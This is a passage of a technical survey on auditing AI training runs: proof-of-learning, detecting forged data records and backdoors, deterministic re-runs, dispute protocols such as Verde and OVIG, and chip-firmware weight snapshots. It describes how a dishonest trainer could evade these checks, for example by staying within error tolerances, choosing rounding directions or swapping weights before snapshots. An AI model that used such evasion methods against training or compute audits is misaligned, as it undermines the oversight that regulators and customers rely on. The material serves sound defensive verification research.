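Here W_{i−1} and W_i are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵ_i is the auditor's result. The false step has an error of 0.67, which is 0.4 divided by the average of 0.8 and 0.4. If the auditor reproduces an honest record of 3.8 as 3.801, the error is 0.00125. A threshold of 0.01 would easily separate the two.

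The right threshold still depends on the chips, the number format, the model, the learning rate and the length of the segment, so the auditor has to measure it. In SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, the auditor trains a model under the same blueprint and re-runs segments of that run to measure the size of honest errors. *PoTS*, by Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), sets the threshold at a quantile of the distances between repeated honest runs. If that quantile is 99%, one honest segment in a hundred fails. An auditor who checks 100 segments then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend re-running a failed segment several times to see whether the recorded checkpoint is an outlier.

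Seddik and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for each re-run by recomputing only the last layers of the model. Training calculates the gradients for these layers first, and they are the same whether or not the earlier layers are updated too. This holds for only one step, because the earlier layers are out of date at the next. The auditor therefore needs the model's state after every step, which means either having 100,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000 for the example run or following the run as it happens. In tests on language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, a check took about a third as long as a training step and detected backdoors when the trainer had poisoned as little as a tenth of a batch. The early layers remain unchecked unless the auditor does the extra computation to include more of them.

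Whatever tolerance the auditor sets, any false record that stays within it will pass. Jia and colleagues conjectured that working backwards from a finished model to a valid record would always take at least as much computation as training the model. Nguyen and colleagues note that later work showed forged records could pass the original check with less computation than honest training.

### Are forged data records detectable?

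In data forging, the checkpoints are genuine but the trainer lies about the examples that produced them. The trainer names other examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way and blames the remaining difference on rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether rounding could explain that difference.

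Researchers trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters on tabular data, handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews, then recomputed the recorded steps ten times. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the largest error from recomputing honestly recorded steps was about 10^−6. When they used existing forging techniques to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large. The factor was similar for float16, a common 16-bit format, but only about 100 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits. An auditor who knows how large honest errors are would catch all of these forgeries.

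This result depends on how much of the batch is false. When Suliman and colleagues replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and used bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the error from honest training. At other points in training, forging a single example produced errors thousands of times too large. An example that appears in every epoch would have to be forged successfully each time, which is unlikely. A language model may be trained on most of its data only once, so repetition gives it less protection.

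The auditor must also set the threshold to suit the hardware the trainer used. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures errors of 10^−8 on one type of graphics chip and sets the threshold there. An honest trainer who used another type could differ by 10^−6 and fail. If the auditor raises the threshold to avoid failing honest trainers, forgeries that the lower threshold would have caught may pass. The example run is even harder to check, because it has over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in these tests and does most of its arithmetic in low precision, where the gap between honest and forged records was smallest.

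A perfect forgery would leave no error. The one-weight network allows this, since (2, 10) and (1, 11) give the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues prove that two different single examples cannot give the same gradient in a fully connected network that sorts inputs into classes. Two different larger batches can, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a matching batch of valid examples, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible. If the trainer committed to its batches before the run, it would also have to choose the false examples without knowing the weights.

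### Proving the work and proving the data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop someone from claiming a model without doing the work of training it. For that purpose, forging a record only has to take more work than an honest run. But a trainer that wants to hide its data has already trained the model and holds genuine checkpoints, and it may be willing to put more work into a false record than it put into the model.

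Choi and colleagues therefore define a harder problem, proof-of-training-data. A trainer uses data D* and settings M* to produce weights W*, along with a record J* such as a series of checkpoints. A valid protocol must satisfy two conditions:

- Pr[auditor accepts D*, M*, J*, W*] ≥ 1 − δ₁
- Pr[auditor rejects D, M, J, W*] ≥ 1 − δ₂, for every false account with D ≠ D* that anyone could feasibly compute

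Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be much smaller than one half. Any protocol that meets these conditions is also a proof of learning. The reverse is not true, because a proof of learning only has to withstand forgers who use less compute than the original training run.

Choi and colleagues aim for a weaker standard than this definition, which is to catch false accounts that differ from the truth in a substantial share of the data. Taken literally, the definition would require the auditor to notice a single changed example, and any check that uses much less computing than retraining would almost certainly miss that. Baker and colleagues point out that the problem becomes easier if the auditor can also measure how much computing the trainer does, since the trainer could then not use unlimited computing for forgery.

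Many researchers have instead tried to test whether the finished model remembers particular data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* why such tests are weak evidence. A data owner would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models that never saw the data. But outsiders do not know exactly what a large model was trained on, and cannot afford to train another without the disputed data. Choi and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because their auditor has the checkpoints. The auditor can compare the model before and after it supposedly saw an example, and can compare that example with others from the same data set that were randomly kept out of training.

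### What a checkpoint remembers

Language models predict recently seen text slightly better than similar text they have not seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better. For an example d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

and the jump in memorization across segment i is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

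Suppose that before a segment, the model has a loss of 3.00 on both the held-out examples and the segment's examples. Afterwards, the loss is 2.98 on the held-out examples and 2.90 on the segment's. M, the difference between the two losses, has risen from 0 to 0.08, which suggests that the model trained on the segment's examples. If both losses had fallen to 2.98, M would still be 0, and the model would have improved in general without any sign of having seen these examples.

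Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models (70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), whose developer, EleutherAI, had released the exact order of the training data. On average, memorization of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports a related effect in finished language models, which have memorized later training data better and contain detectable traces of the training order.

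The auditor can use this to check the declared order. If a checkpoint did not come from the declared segment, about half of the segment's examples should show a jump above the median for all the training data, and the chance that 65 or more out of 100 would do so is only about 0.2%.

The test takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, which for the example run would be 3.7 hours on the 24 chips. For each segment, the auditor calculates losses for 1% of its examples at two checkpoints, and for the same number of held-out examples and the same number of randomly chosen training examples at one checkpoint. The number of loss calculations is therefore 4% of the number of examples in the segment, and each takes about a third as much computation as training on the same example. This lets the auditor test all 1,000 segments and re-run only the suspicious ones and a random sample of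 the rest.

The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of modern models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the jumps for trained and held-out examples overlapped closely, while the model with 1 billion parameters still showed a clear difference. All these experiments used language models. Choi and colleagues expect that image models, which often see a smaller data set many times, may need a different version of the test.

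### How small an omission or addition the tests caught

To find omissions, the auditor looks at the held-out examples whose jump is in the lowest tenth. Few examples that the model trained on should fall that low, but skipped examples behave like held-out ones. If the trainer skipped half of a segment, about a tenth of the skipped examples will fall below the line, which is 5% of the whole segment. Dividing the share of the segment's examples below the line by the share of held-out examples below it gives

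λ = 5% / 10% = 0.5

so at most about half of the segment was skipped. Some examples that the model did train on also fall below the line, which makes λ an upper limit rather than an exact estimate. A high value is a reason to re-run the segment, but does not prove that anything is missing.

Added data needs a different check, because the auditor cannot test for examples it does not know about. The memorization test showed nothing unusual in segments with added data. But the extra training often moved the weights further than in neighboring segments, and re-running such a segment on the declared data produced different weights.

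| False record | Model | Smallest amount tested | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples left out | GPT-2 | 5% of a segment | Memorization test on 1% of the data |
| Computer code added to web text | GPT-2 | 5% of a segment | Re-running the segment |
| More text from the same source | Pythia, 70 million parameters | 1/32 of a segment (about 3%) | Re-running the segment |

The omission test worked well on GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models but gave no useful limit for the smallest. For the model with 1 billion parameters, λ was only about 0.05 for complete data even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, so trainers may not need to save checkpoints very often for this test. Choi and colleagues also tested records that joined two separate runs. In these records, the weights jumped and the model's memory of earlier segments ended abruptly where the runs met. Checkpoints that did not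 come from training lacked the usual memory of the latest data.

A GPT-2 segment in these tests contained 491 million tokens, so 5% of it is about 25 million tokens, or roughly 200 books. Checking whether a developer used a particular copyrighted novel, or looking for a backdoor, would require a far more sensitive test. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot detect such small additions, or small direct changes to the weights. If a trainer adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments, the weights may not change enough to arouse suspicion, and the auditor might never re-run those segments. The researchers also could not rule out that a trainer might hide larger changes by misreporting its settings or combining several kinds of forgery. They present the tests as an opening proposal for others to attack and improve.

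Liu and Sharma observe that statistical methods can usually show only that a model used certain data. Many rules and licenses instead require that a model did not use certain data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof of exclusion as a separate unsolved problem. Re-running every segment from a verified start could in principle show that the model used no other data, provided the threshold is tight enough, but the auditor would have to repeat the whole training run.

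### What the auditor has to see

For the memorization tests, the auditor needs the weights at every checkpoint and the text of the sampled examples. In the example run, the weights take up 14 GB per checkpoint in the lower precision, or 14 TB for all 1,000 checkpoints. The auditor reads only a small part of the data but receives the complete model at every checkpoint, including the finished version.

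Re-running a segment also exposes every example in it. How much of the whole data set the auditor sees this way depends on how many times the run passes through the data. Jia and colleagues calculate the expected share as

1 − (1 − q)^E

where q is the fraction of each epoch that the auditor re-runs and E is the number of epochs. For their image classifiers, with 200 epochs, re-running just 1% of each epoch would reveal 87% of the training pictures. Re-running a tenth would reveal practically all of them. If the example run passes through its data only once, the auditor would see about a tenth of it by re-running 100 segments.

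The auditor needs the actual weights at both ends of the segment to rerun it and measure how far the result is from the saved checkpoint. Hashes are not enough for this comparison, because even the smallest rounding difference gives the auditor's result a completely different hash.

The auditor must also be able to inspect the code, which might load finished weights instead of training the model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each update to have the form

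W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

where the g's are the gradients so far and u is a short, simple rule. The auditor could then calculate the gradients with a function it already trusts. This would leave much less of the trainer's code to examine, mainly the part that computes the model's answers.

Choi and colleagues assume the auditor can be trusted with all this material. Jia and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods for keeping the training data private, though these require more computation. Shavit proposes an isolated cluster that would protect both the data and the model, but for the memorization tests it would have to hold the weights from every checkpoint, not just those for the segments the auditor wants to re-run.

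## Making re-runs match exactly and settling disputes

If two honest runs ended in exactly the same weights, the auditor would not need a distance threshold. It could hash its own final weights and compare the 32-byte result with the hash the trainer published. A false record that differed in a single bit would fail, and rounding errors could not build up over a long run. Researchers have achieved this in several ways, and the overhead depends mainly on whether the trainer and the auditor use the same type of chip.

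### Why honest runs differ

Computers do most training arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, and the chip rounds the result of every addition to fit. The order of the additions therefore matters, as an example from Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, shows:

- (10^8 + 10^−6) − 10^8 = 0
- (10^8 − 10^8) + 10^−6 = 10^−6

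In the top line, 10^−6 is too small to change 10^8, so rounding removes it. In the bottom line, the large numbers cancel before the small one is added.

A training step contains many long sums, and a graphics chip splits them among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava and colleagues explain that chip types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software libraries split the same multiplication differently on each type. Delays in reading memory also change the order in which the pieces finish.

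Results can vary even on a single chip. In attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others, each piece of the gradient calculation normally adds its share to a total as soon as it is ready. When Qiang and colleagues repeated an identical gradient calculation ten times, the largest deviation averaged 0.00024 for one kind of attention and 0.00049 for another.

Fixing the order of addition on one type of chip does not make its results match those from another type. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, meaning the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, meaning the same result on different hardware. It lists several other obstacles to reproducibility. Hardware can compute a × b + c with one rounding or with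 two. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different chips, unless the program calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

### The price of determinism on one type of chip

An auditor with the same chips as the trainer can get exact agreement with fairly little extra computing time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips, computing every sum in a fixed order. Each step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. These slowdowns would add between 4 and 23 hours to the 11.6-day example run.

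Attention caused most of the delay, while matrix multiplications added only about 0.8%. A large matrix multiplication has so many separate outputs that the chip can stay busy without splitting any sum. In attention, different parts of the chip contribute to the same sums, and adding in a fixed order forces some of them to wait. The deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, can reduce the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%.

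Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by rearranging the work so that different parts of the chip add to different sums at any moment. This made the deterministic gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast, though the worst case would still be at least 20% slower than the ordinary program. Whole model layers ran about 5% faster on average. In one test with sequences of 16,384 tokens, the new schedule was slightly slower than the old, because coordinating so many parts of the chip took longer than the waiting it avoided.

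Trainers of very large models often split each layer across several chips, which then have to add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast way of doing this inside a server was not deterministic for messages above 128 MB. The two deterministic settings reduced communication bandwidth by 64% and 89%. They estimate that the better setting could add 6–10% to the time per step, or much less if the chips can compute while they communicate, but they have not measured this in a full training run. Their figures of 1.6–8.2% therefore apply only to runs that do not split layers.

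Some developers may already accept the overhead of deterministic training. Qiang and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, write that companies increasingly train this way because it helps them diagnose failures.

### Logging the close calls

An auditor whose chips differ from the trainer's needs another method. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round, which usually removes the small differences between the chips' results.

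Rounding alone is not enough. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers. If the trainer's chip gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3, and from then on the two runs drift apart. The trainer therefore keeps a log of such close calls:

1. The trainer calculates each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds every output to the nearest 32-bit number.
2. For each output, it logs "up", "down" or "ignore". It logs a direction only if the value was close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers.
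3. It hashes the weights at regular intervals and puts the hashes into a Merkle tree.
4. The auditor repeats the training with the log at hand. Where its own rounding went the opposite way from a logged direction, it adopts the trainer's choice.

In the example, the log contains "down", so the auditor changes its 3 to a 2. The "ignore" entries prevent a different mistake. If the trainer gets 1.9999 and the auditor gets 2.0001, both round to 2. But the trainer rounded up, so an auditor who copied that direction would round 2.0001 up to 3.

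Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of NVIDIA chip: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, for 100 epochs and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on Shakespeare. Every pairing of trainer and auditor chips produced identical weights. Rounding and logging made training take 1.2–1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3–1.7 times as long. Training and auditing one step of another image classifier took 6 seconds in total, compared with 22 minutes for a zero-knowledge proof of a similar step. However, the auditor has to see the data and the model, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep hidden.

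The main drawback is the size of the log. After compression it took up 18–20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91–96 MB for ResNet-50. Saving GPT-2's weights after every step, as the strictest form of proof-of-learning would require, takes 2.78 GB each time, about 140 times as much. But the log grows with the number of values the model computes, and the GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens per step. The example run processes about 2.4 million tokens per step, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. At GPT-2's rate of 35 KB per token, its log would take up 84 GB per step, or 8,400 TB in total, compared with 98 TB for all the checkpoints. A 7-billion-parameter model would also compute more values per token than GPT-2, which would make the log even larger.

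The auditor used almost none of this log, making only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, fewer than one for every 10 million entries. In these tests, rounding more coarsely removed the need for corrections and had little effect on model quality. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, object that differences between chips are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. Calculating in higher precision also gives up much of the speed of the 16-bit formats that developers now use.

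The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. A trainer that knows which chips the auditor will use can choose the direction of each close call, so n close calls allow up to 2^n different final models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice, because every one of these models comes from the declared data and settings. The differences they measured between chips were also smaller than those caused by reordering the data. They leave a full analysis of such manipulation to future work.

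### Using the same order on every chip

Arun and colleagues avoid the log with RepOps, a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. Each output of a matrix multiplication is one long sum, and the chip can work on many outputs at once but adds the terms within each sum one after another. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 67% longer on an A100 chip and 374% longer on a T4, an older chip with less memory. This version of the library worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one chip at a time.

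By September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, had extended the approach to a cluster. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 chips. The order of the data does not depend on the number of chips, and the chips combine their gradients in a fixed order. An outsider can therefore replay any step on one NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor by doing the 48 chips' work in sequence. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

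On the same six servers, ordinary software trained the same design 5.2 times as fast. That comparison leaves out hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step. With hashing included, as in the actual run, ordinary software was 6.7 times as fast. On a single server, reproducible calculations in a standard 16-bit format were 12.2 times slower than ordinary ones.

The Open-1B team reduced this overhead by using 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training entirely with integers would remove the problem of non-matching sums, but that no leading model is trained this way. The 8-bit arithmetic reduced Open-1B's quality somewhat, with a final loss about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit version.

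| Method | Where results match exactly | Largest test | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic settings (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Chips of the same type | 7 billion parameters, 8 chips | 1.6–8.2% longer |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three types of NVIDIA chip | 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times as long |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Different types of chip | Training: 1 billion parameters, 1 chip | 67% longer on an A100 |
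| RepOps on a cluster (Donaghy and colleagues) | NVIDIA and Apple chips, ordinary processors | 1.6 billion parameters, 48 chips | 5.2 times as long, or 6.7 with hashing |

These figures support Shavit's suggestion of keeping a trusted cluster for each type of training chip. For a large run, buying matching chips for the auditor may cost far less than making training several times slower.

The final hash of the run proves that the model was trained as declared only if somebody has replayed every step, although Donaghy and colleagues call it definitive proof. Replaying every step takes at least as much computation as the original run, or about 32,000 H100-hours. They propose sharing the work among many volunteers, each of whom would certify a few steps.

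### Searching for the first disagreement

When a trainer and a challenger reach different final weights, a referee must decide who is right without repeating the whole run. Cryptographers solved this problem for ordinary programs with a method called refereed delegation, which *TAO* (2025) traces through to blockchain systems such as Truebit and Arbitrum. Srivastava and colleagues apply it to training. If the trainer in the example run planted a backdoor in step 61,237, the dispute would go like this:

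1. The challenger repeats the run from the committed start, data and settings. Both sides hash the model's state every 100 steps and build a Merkle tree, and the two roots differ.
2. They compare the hashes for the left half of the tree. If these match, the first disagreement is in the right half; otherwise it is in the left half. They repeat this within the chosen half. With 1,000 segments, the search takes 10 rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. It shows that they agree at step 61,200 but not at step 61,300.
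3. Both sides run those 100 steps again and hash the state after each one. Another 7 rounds, enough for up to 128 steps, show that they agree after step 61,236 but not after step 61,237.
4. The referee takes the state they agree on and the committed batch, computes step 61,237 and hashes the result. Whoever gave a different hash loses.

The referee computes one step out of 100,000, which takes 10 seconds on 24 chips. The challenger has to repeat the entire run, but is then certain to catch a backdoor inserted in a single step, whereas re-running 100 random segments would have a 10% chance of catching it. A trainer that does not reveal a requested hash in time loses the dispute.

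Halving keeps each message short, but it isn't always necessary, since all 1,000 checkpoint hashes in the example run would fit in one 32 KB message. Arun and colleagues send the hashes together in Verde, their protocol for such disputes. Each side saves a limited number of checkpoints, finds the disputed stretch, runs it again with more frequent checkpoints and repeats the process until one step remains. Each side has to repeat less than 6% of the training with 20 checkpoints per round and about 1% with 100, though 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up a few terabytes.

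### Verde: from one step to one operation

Even one training step of a large model may be too much computation for the referee, so Verde continues the search within the step, which it treats as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplications. The graph covers computing the model's outputs and gradients and updating the weights and optimizer. For each operation, both sides record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash they compared earlier is the Merkle root of these records, so neither side can change its records once the search reaches the step.

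The referee finds the first operation on which the two records differ, and settles the dispute according to the kind of difference:

- If the operations or their connections differ, the referee checks them against the model the customer specified.
- If the inputs differ, the referee asks for a Merkle path to the starting checkpoint, or looks up the output of the earlier operation that produced them. Both sides have already agreed on that output.
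- If only the outputs differ, the referee computes the operation itself.

According to Arun and colleagues, this needs about a hundredth as much computing and communication as checking a whole step. They estimate that even the largest operation in most language models, once divided into smaller ones, needs only dozens of megabytes of the referee's memory.

### Somebody honest has to re-run the work

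Refereed disputes expose a false result only if at least one honest party repeats the training. In Verde, the customer hires two or more providers to do the same job, and the correct result is accepted if at least one of them is honest. If they all cheat in different ways, the referee rejects all but one and accepts that one's false result. If they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data center.

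A customer who hires two providers for every training run pays at least double, plus the cost of making their results match. Srivastava and colleagues avoid part of this expense by calling in an auditor only when the customer suspects foul play, but a well-hidden backdoor may not arouse suspicion.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the challenger ends up with a complete copy of the model. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that two competing providers could audit each other. But for the most advanced models, the few companies with enough chips to repeat a run are the trainer's direct rivals. A trusted cluster like Shavit's would have to be large enough to repeat the whole run.

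### Settling disputes without an exact match

Two protocols accept small differences instead of eliminating them. *TAO* searches for a disputed operation much as Verde does, but compares results using an error tolerance measured for each type of operation. When the search ends, the referee checks the disputed operation's result against a mathematical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose, a committee votes, using tolerances measured on real hardware.

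*OVIG* has a committee re-run randomly chosen segments instead of searching for the first disagreement. The committee compares gradients rather than weights. Each member calculates one gradient from the weights it reached and another from the weights the trainer recorded, using the same batch for both. A single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights, so each member compares the whole spread of differences, from smallest to largest, with limits measured in honest runs on ten types of NVIDIA and AMD chip.

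In tests on language and image models, this check caught every segment in which the trainer had dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, secretly used lower precision or altered the inputs. The researchers also simulated an attack by a trainer who knew the limits and pushed the model toward chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. Without any check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. Under *OVIG*, the attack changed none, even with segments of 2,000 steps. A check based on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, let the attack change every targeted answer at that segment length.

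In an estimate for fine-tuning 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, having five committee members check 5% of the run added 14.3% to the total computation. Saving the training state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. Rounding logs would have needed about 1,149 times as much storage, partly because they must cover the entire model even when only a small part is trained.

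The perfect detection rate applies only to segments the committee opens. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, the example run would need only 4.9 TB of storage, but a 5% audit would open three of its 50 segments. A trainer who tampered with one segment would escape detection 94% of the time. To deter such tampering, *OVIG* requires a deposit that the trainer loses if caught. In the fine-tuning example, the required deposit was about $493 when the committee checked 5% of the run and $2,436 when it checked 1%.

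*OVIG* also needs an honest majority on the committee, whereas one honest challenger is enough in Verde. OVIG's limits come from measurements, which may need to be repeated for a new model, training method or type of chip. When the researchers applied limits measured on one data set to another, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments.

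## Saving weights to storage when a set condition is met

An auditor can only re-run what the trainer has recorded. If the trainer does not disclose a run, it publishes no commitments for that run, and the auditor has nothing to challenge. Shavit therefore proposed in 2023 that the chips themselves create part of the record, at times the trainer does not choose.

### From the chip to the inspector

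Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so trainers split the weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. If the example run spreads its 7 billion weights evenly over 24 chips, each chip holds about 290 million of them, or roughly 0.6 GB at two bytes per weight. Every training step updates these weights, so each chip's memory always holds the current version of its shard.

Shavit's design uses the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the device. It works as follows:

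1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It sends a copy of the shard to the host computer, which saves it in the trainer's own storage.
3. It computes a hash of the shard.
4. It writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can change. Alternatively, it signs the hash with the chip's private key and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. The chip then cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt.
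5. The trainer periodically reports the hashes from its chips, together with a hashed transcript of the run behind each one.
6. Inspectors examine a random sample of the chips to check these reports.

The inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which also shows that the trainer has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The inspection can take place at the data center, or the trainer can remove any sensitive storage and send the chips to a neutral site.

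Suppose chip 7 in the example run took a snapshot after step 48,130. The trainer hands over the saved shard, and its hash shows that it is the right one. The auditor then loads the checkpoint from step 48,100, runs 30 steps and compares chip 7's part of the result with the shard. On 24 similar chips this takes five minutes. Unless the two match exactly, the auditor measures the distance between their weights, to allow for rounding differences. A snapshot taken mid-update would mix old and new weights, and the auditor would have to allow for that too. To keep the model secret, both sides would do all this on a trusted cluster.

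A match shows only that the shard fits the nearest checkpoint. That checkpoint could have come from undeclared training, so the auditor still has to test the rest of the transcript.

The trainer must supply a transcript for every snapshot the auditor asks about, including those from small experiments, because a shard does not reveal the size of the run it came from. The trainer therefore has to keep transcripts of everything the monitored chips have trained. Shavit leaves open whether a trainer could prove in some simpler way that a chip was used only for a short run.

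### What sets off a snapshot

Shavit proposes saving snapshots of the weights at random moments. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chips that count their operations and halt at a limit. Reaching such a limit could also trigger a snapshot.

| Trigger | Can the trainer foresee it? | What the trainer could do | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
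| Random moments | No, if the chip's random numbers are secure | React only afterwards | Shavit |
| Every so many steps | Yes | Load harmless weights just before each snapshot | Nobody in these sources; a logical possibility |
| A compute threshold | Yes, by keeping its own count | Swap the weights, or stop just short of the threshold | Petrie and Aarne propose counting and halting; a snapshot at that point is only a logical possibility |
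| A signal from the auditor | Not in advance, but it may see the signal arrive | Delay the signal and swap the weights first | Shavit, as a possible alternative |

With random triggering, the firmware has the same tiny probability of interrupting the chip at every clock cycle. A chip that took a snapshot a minute ago is therefore as likely to take another in the next minute as one that has gone weeks without one. The trainer notices each snapshot, because the chip pauses and a copy arrives in storage. It then knows which weights it will have to explain, which could help it forge a transcript.

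Another weakness of counting steps is that the firmware receives only a stream of operations, so it would have to rely on the trainer's software to report when a step ends.

A compute threshold would fit laws based on the number of operations. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, chips attach their operation counts to the data they send, so the receiving chip can track how much computing went into that data. Each chip has its own entry to prevent double counting. For example, if one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the total should be 3,000. With a single running total, the first chip could add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and wrongly get 5,000.

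The trainer could still stop at the limit, export the weights and load them again as data for a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying unexplained incoming data by three months. With a limit of 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 through ten restarts would then take at least 30 months.

An auditor's signal could tell all the chips to save their weights at once, so the cluster would pause once instead of once for each chip. But the signal has to travel through the trainer's network. A strict deadline for answering could leave the trainer too little time to swap the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest randomly timed queries with fast answers for the related purpose of confirming that a chip is still running the required firmware. They note that this may not work in a data center cut off from outside networks.

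### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates how many chips an auditor must inspect to have a good chance of finding a snapshot from a large run:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

The symbols mean:

- s: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p: the desired probability of finding at least one snapshot from the run
- H: the size of the run, in operations
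- a: the number of operations one chip can perform per day
- T: the length of the run, in days
- C: the number of chips the trainer owns
- f: the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- Tₘ: the length of a monitoring period, in days

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. The logarithms convert the chance of success per inspection into the total number of inspections needed, and multiplying by Tₘ/T spreads this total over the monitoring periods.

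Suppose a trainer with 100,000 chips does a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. The run lasts 365 days, and each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day. The auditor wants a 90% chance of success with monitoring periods of 30 days.

- The run needs 314 chips, or 0.314% of the trainer's stock.
- Each of these chips has a 95% chance of taking a snapshot in 30 days.
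- One inspection therefore has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence.
- log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298) gives 771 inspections over the year, as in Shavit's paper.
- Multiplying by 30/365 gives about 63 inspections per monitoring period.

A trainer could finish the same run in 30 days with about 3,800 chips, and the auditor would then need 62 inspections. The formula assumes that chips always run at full speed, so the run needs fewer chips and is harder to find. At 40% of full speed, the year-long run would occupy 785 chips, and 25 inspections per period would be enough.

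A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit cannot prove a violation, because the trainer might have stopped there. H therefore counts only the operations after the limit, and Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. To be confident of catching every run of 10^25 operations, a regulator would have to set the limit at half that figure, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

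Taking snapshots more often could reduce the number of inspections only from 771 to about 732 a year, even if every chip had a snapshot. But at 0.01 snapshots per chip per day, the auditor would need about 2,800 inspections a year.

Shavit also examines whether a trainer could avoid detection by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to find one of them, but gives the auditor more monitoring periods. Even if the run takes 100 times as long, the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

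The example run uses 24 chips for 11.6 days, or 278 chip-days, so at 0.1 snapshots per chip per day it produces about 28 snapshots. That is an average of 1.16 per chip. The chance that a given chip has none is e^(−1.16), or 31%, so about 16 of the 24 chips would have at least one snapshot. If the trainer used 240 chips for a tenth of the time, there would still be about 28 snapshots, but on about 26 different chips.

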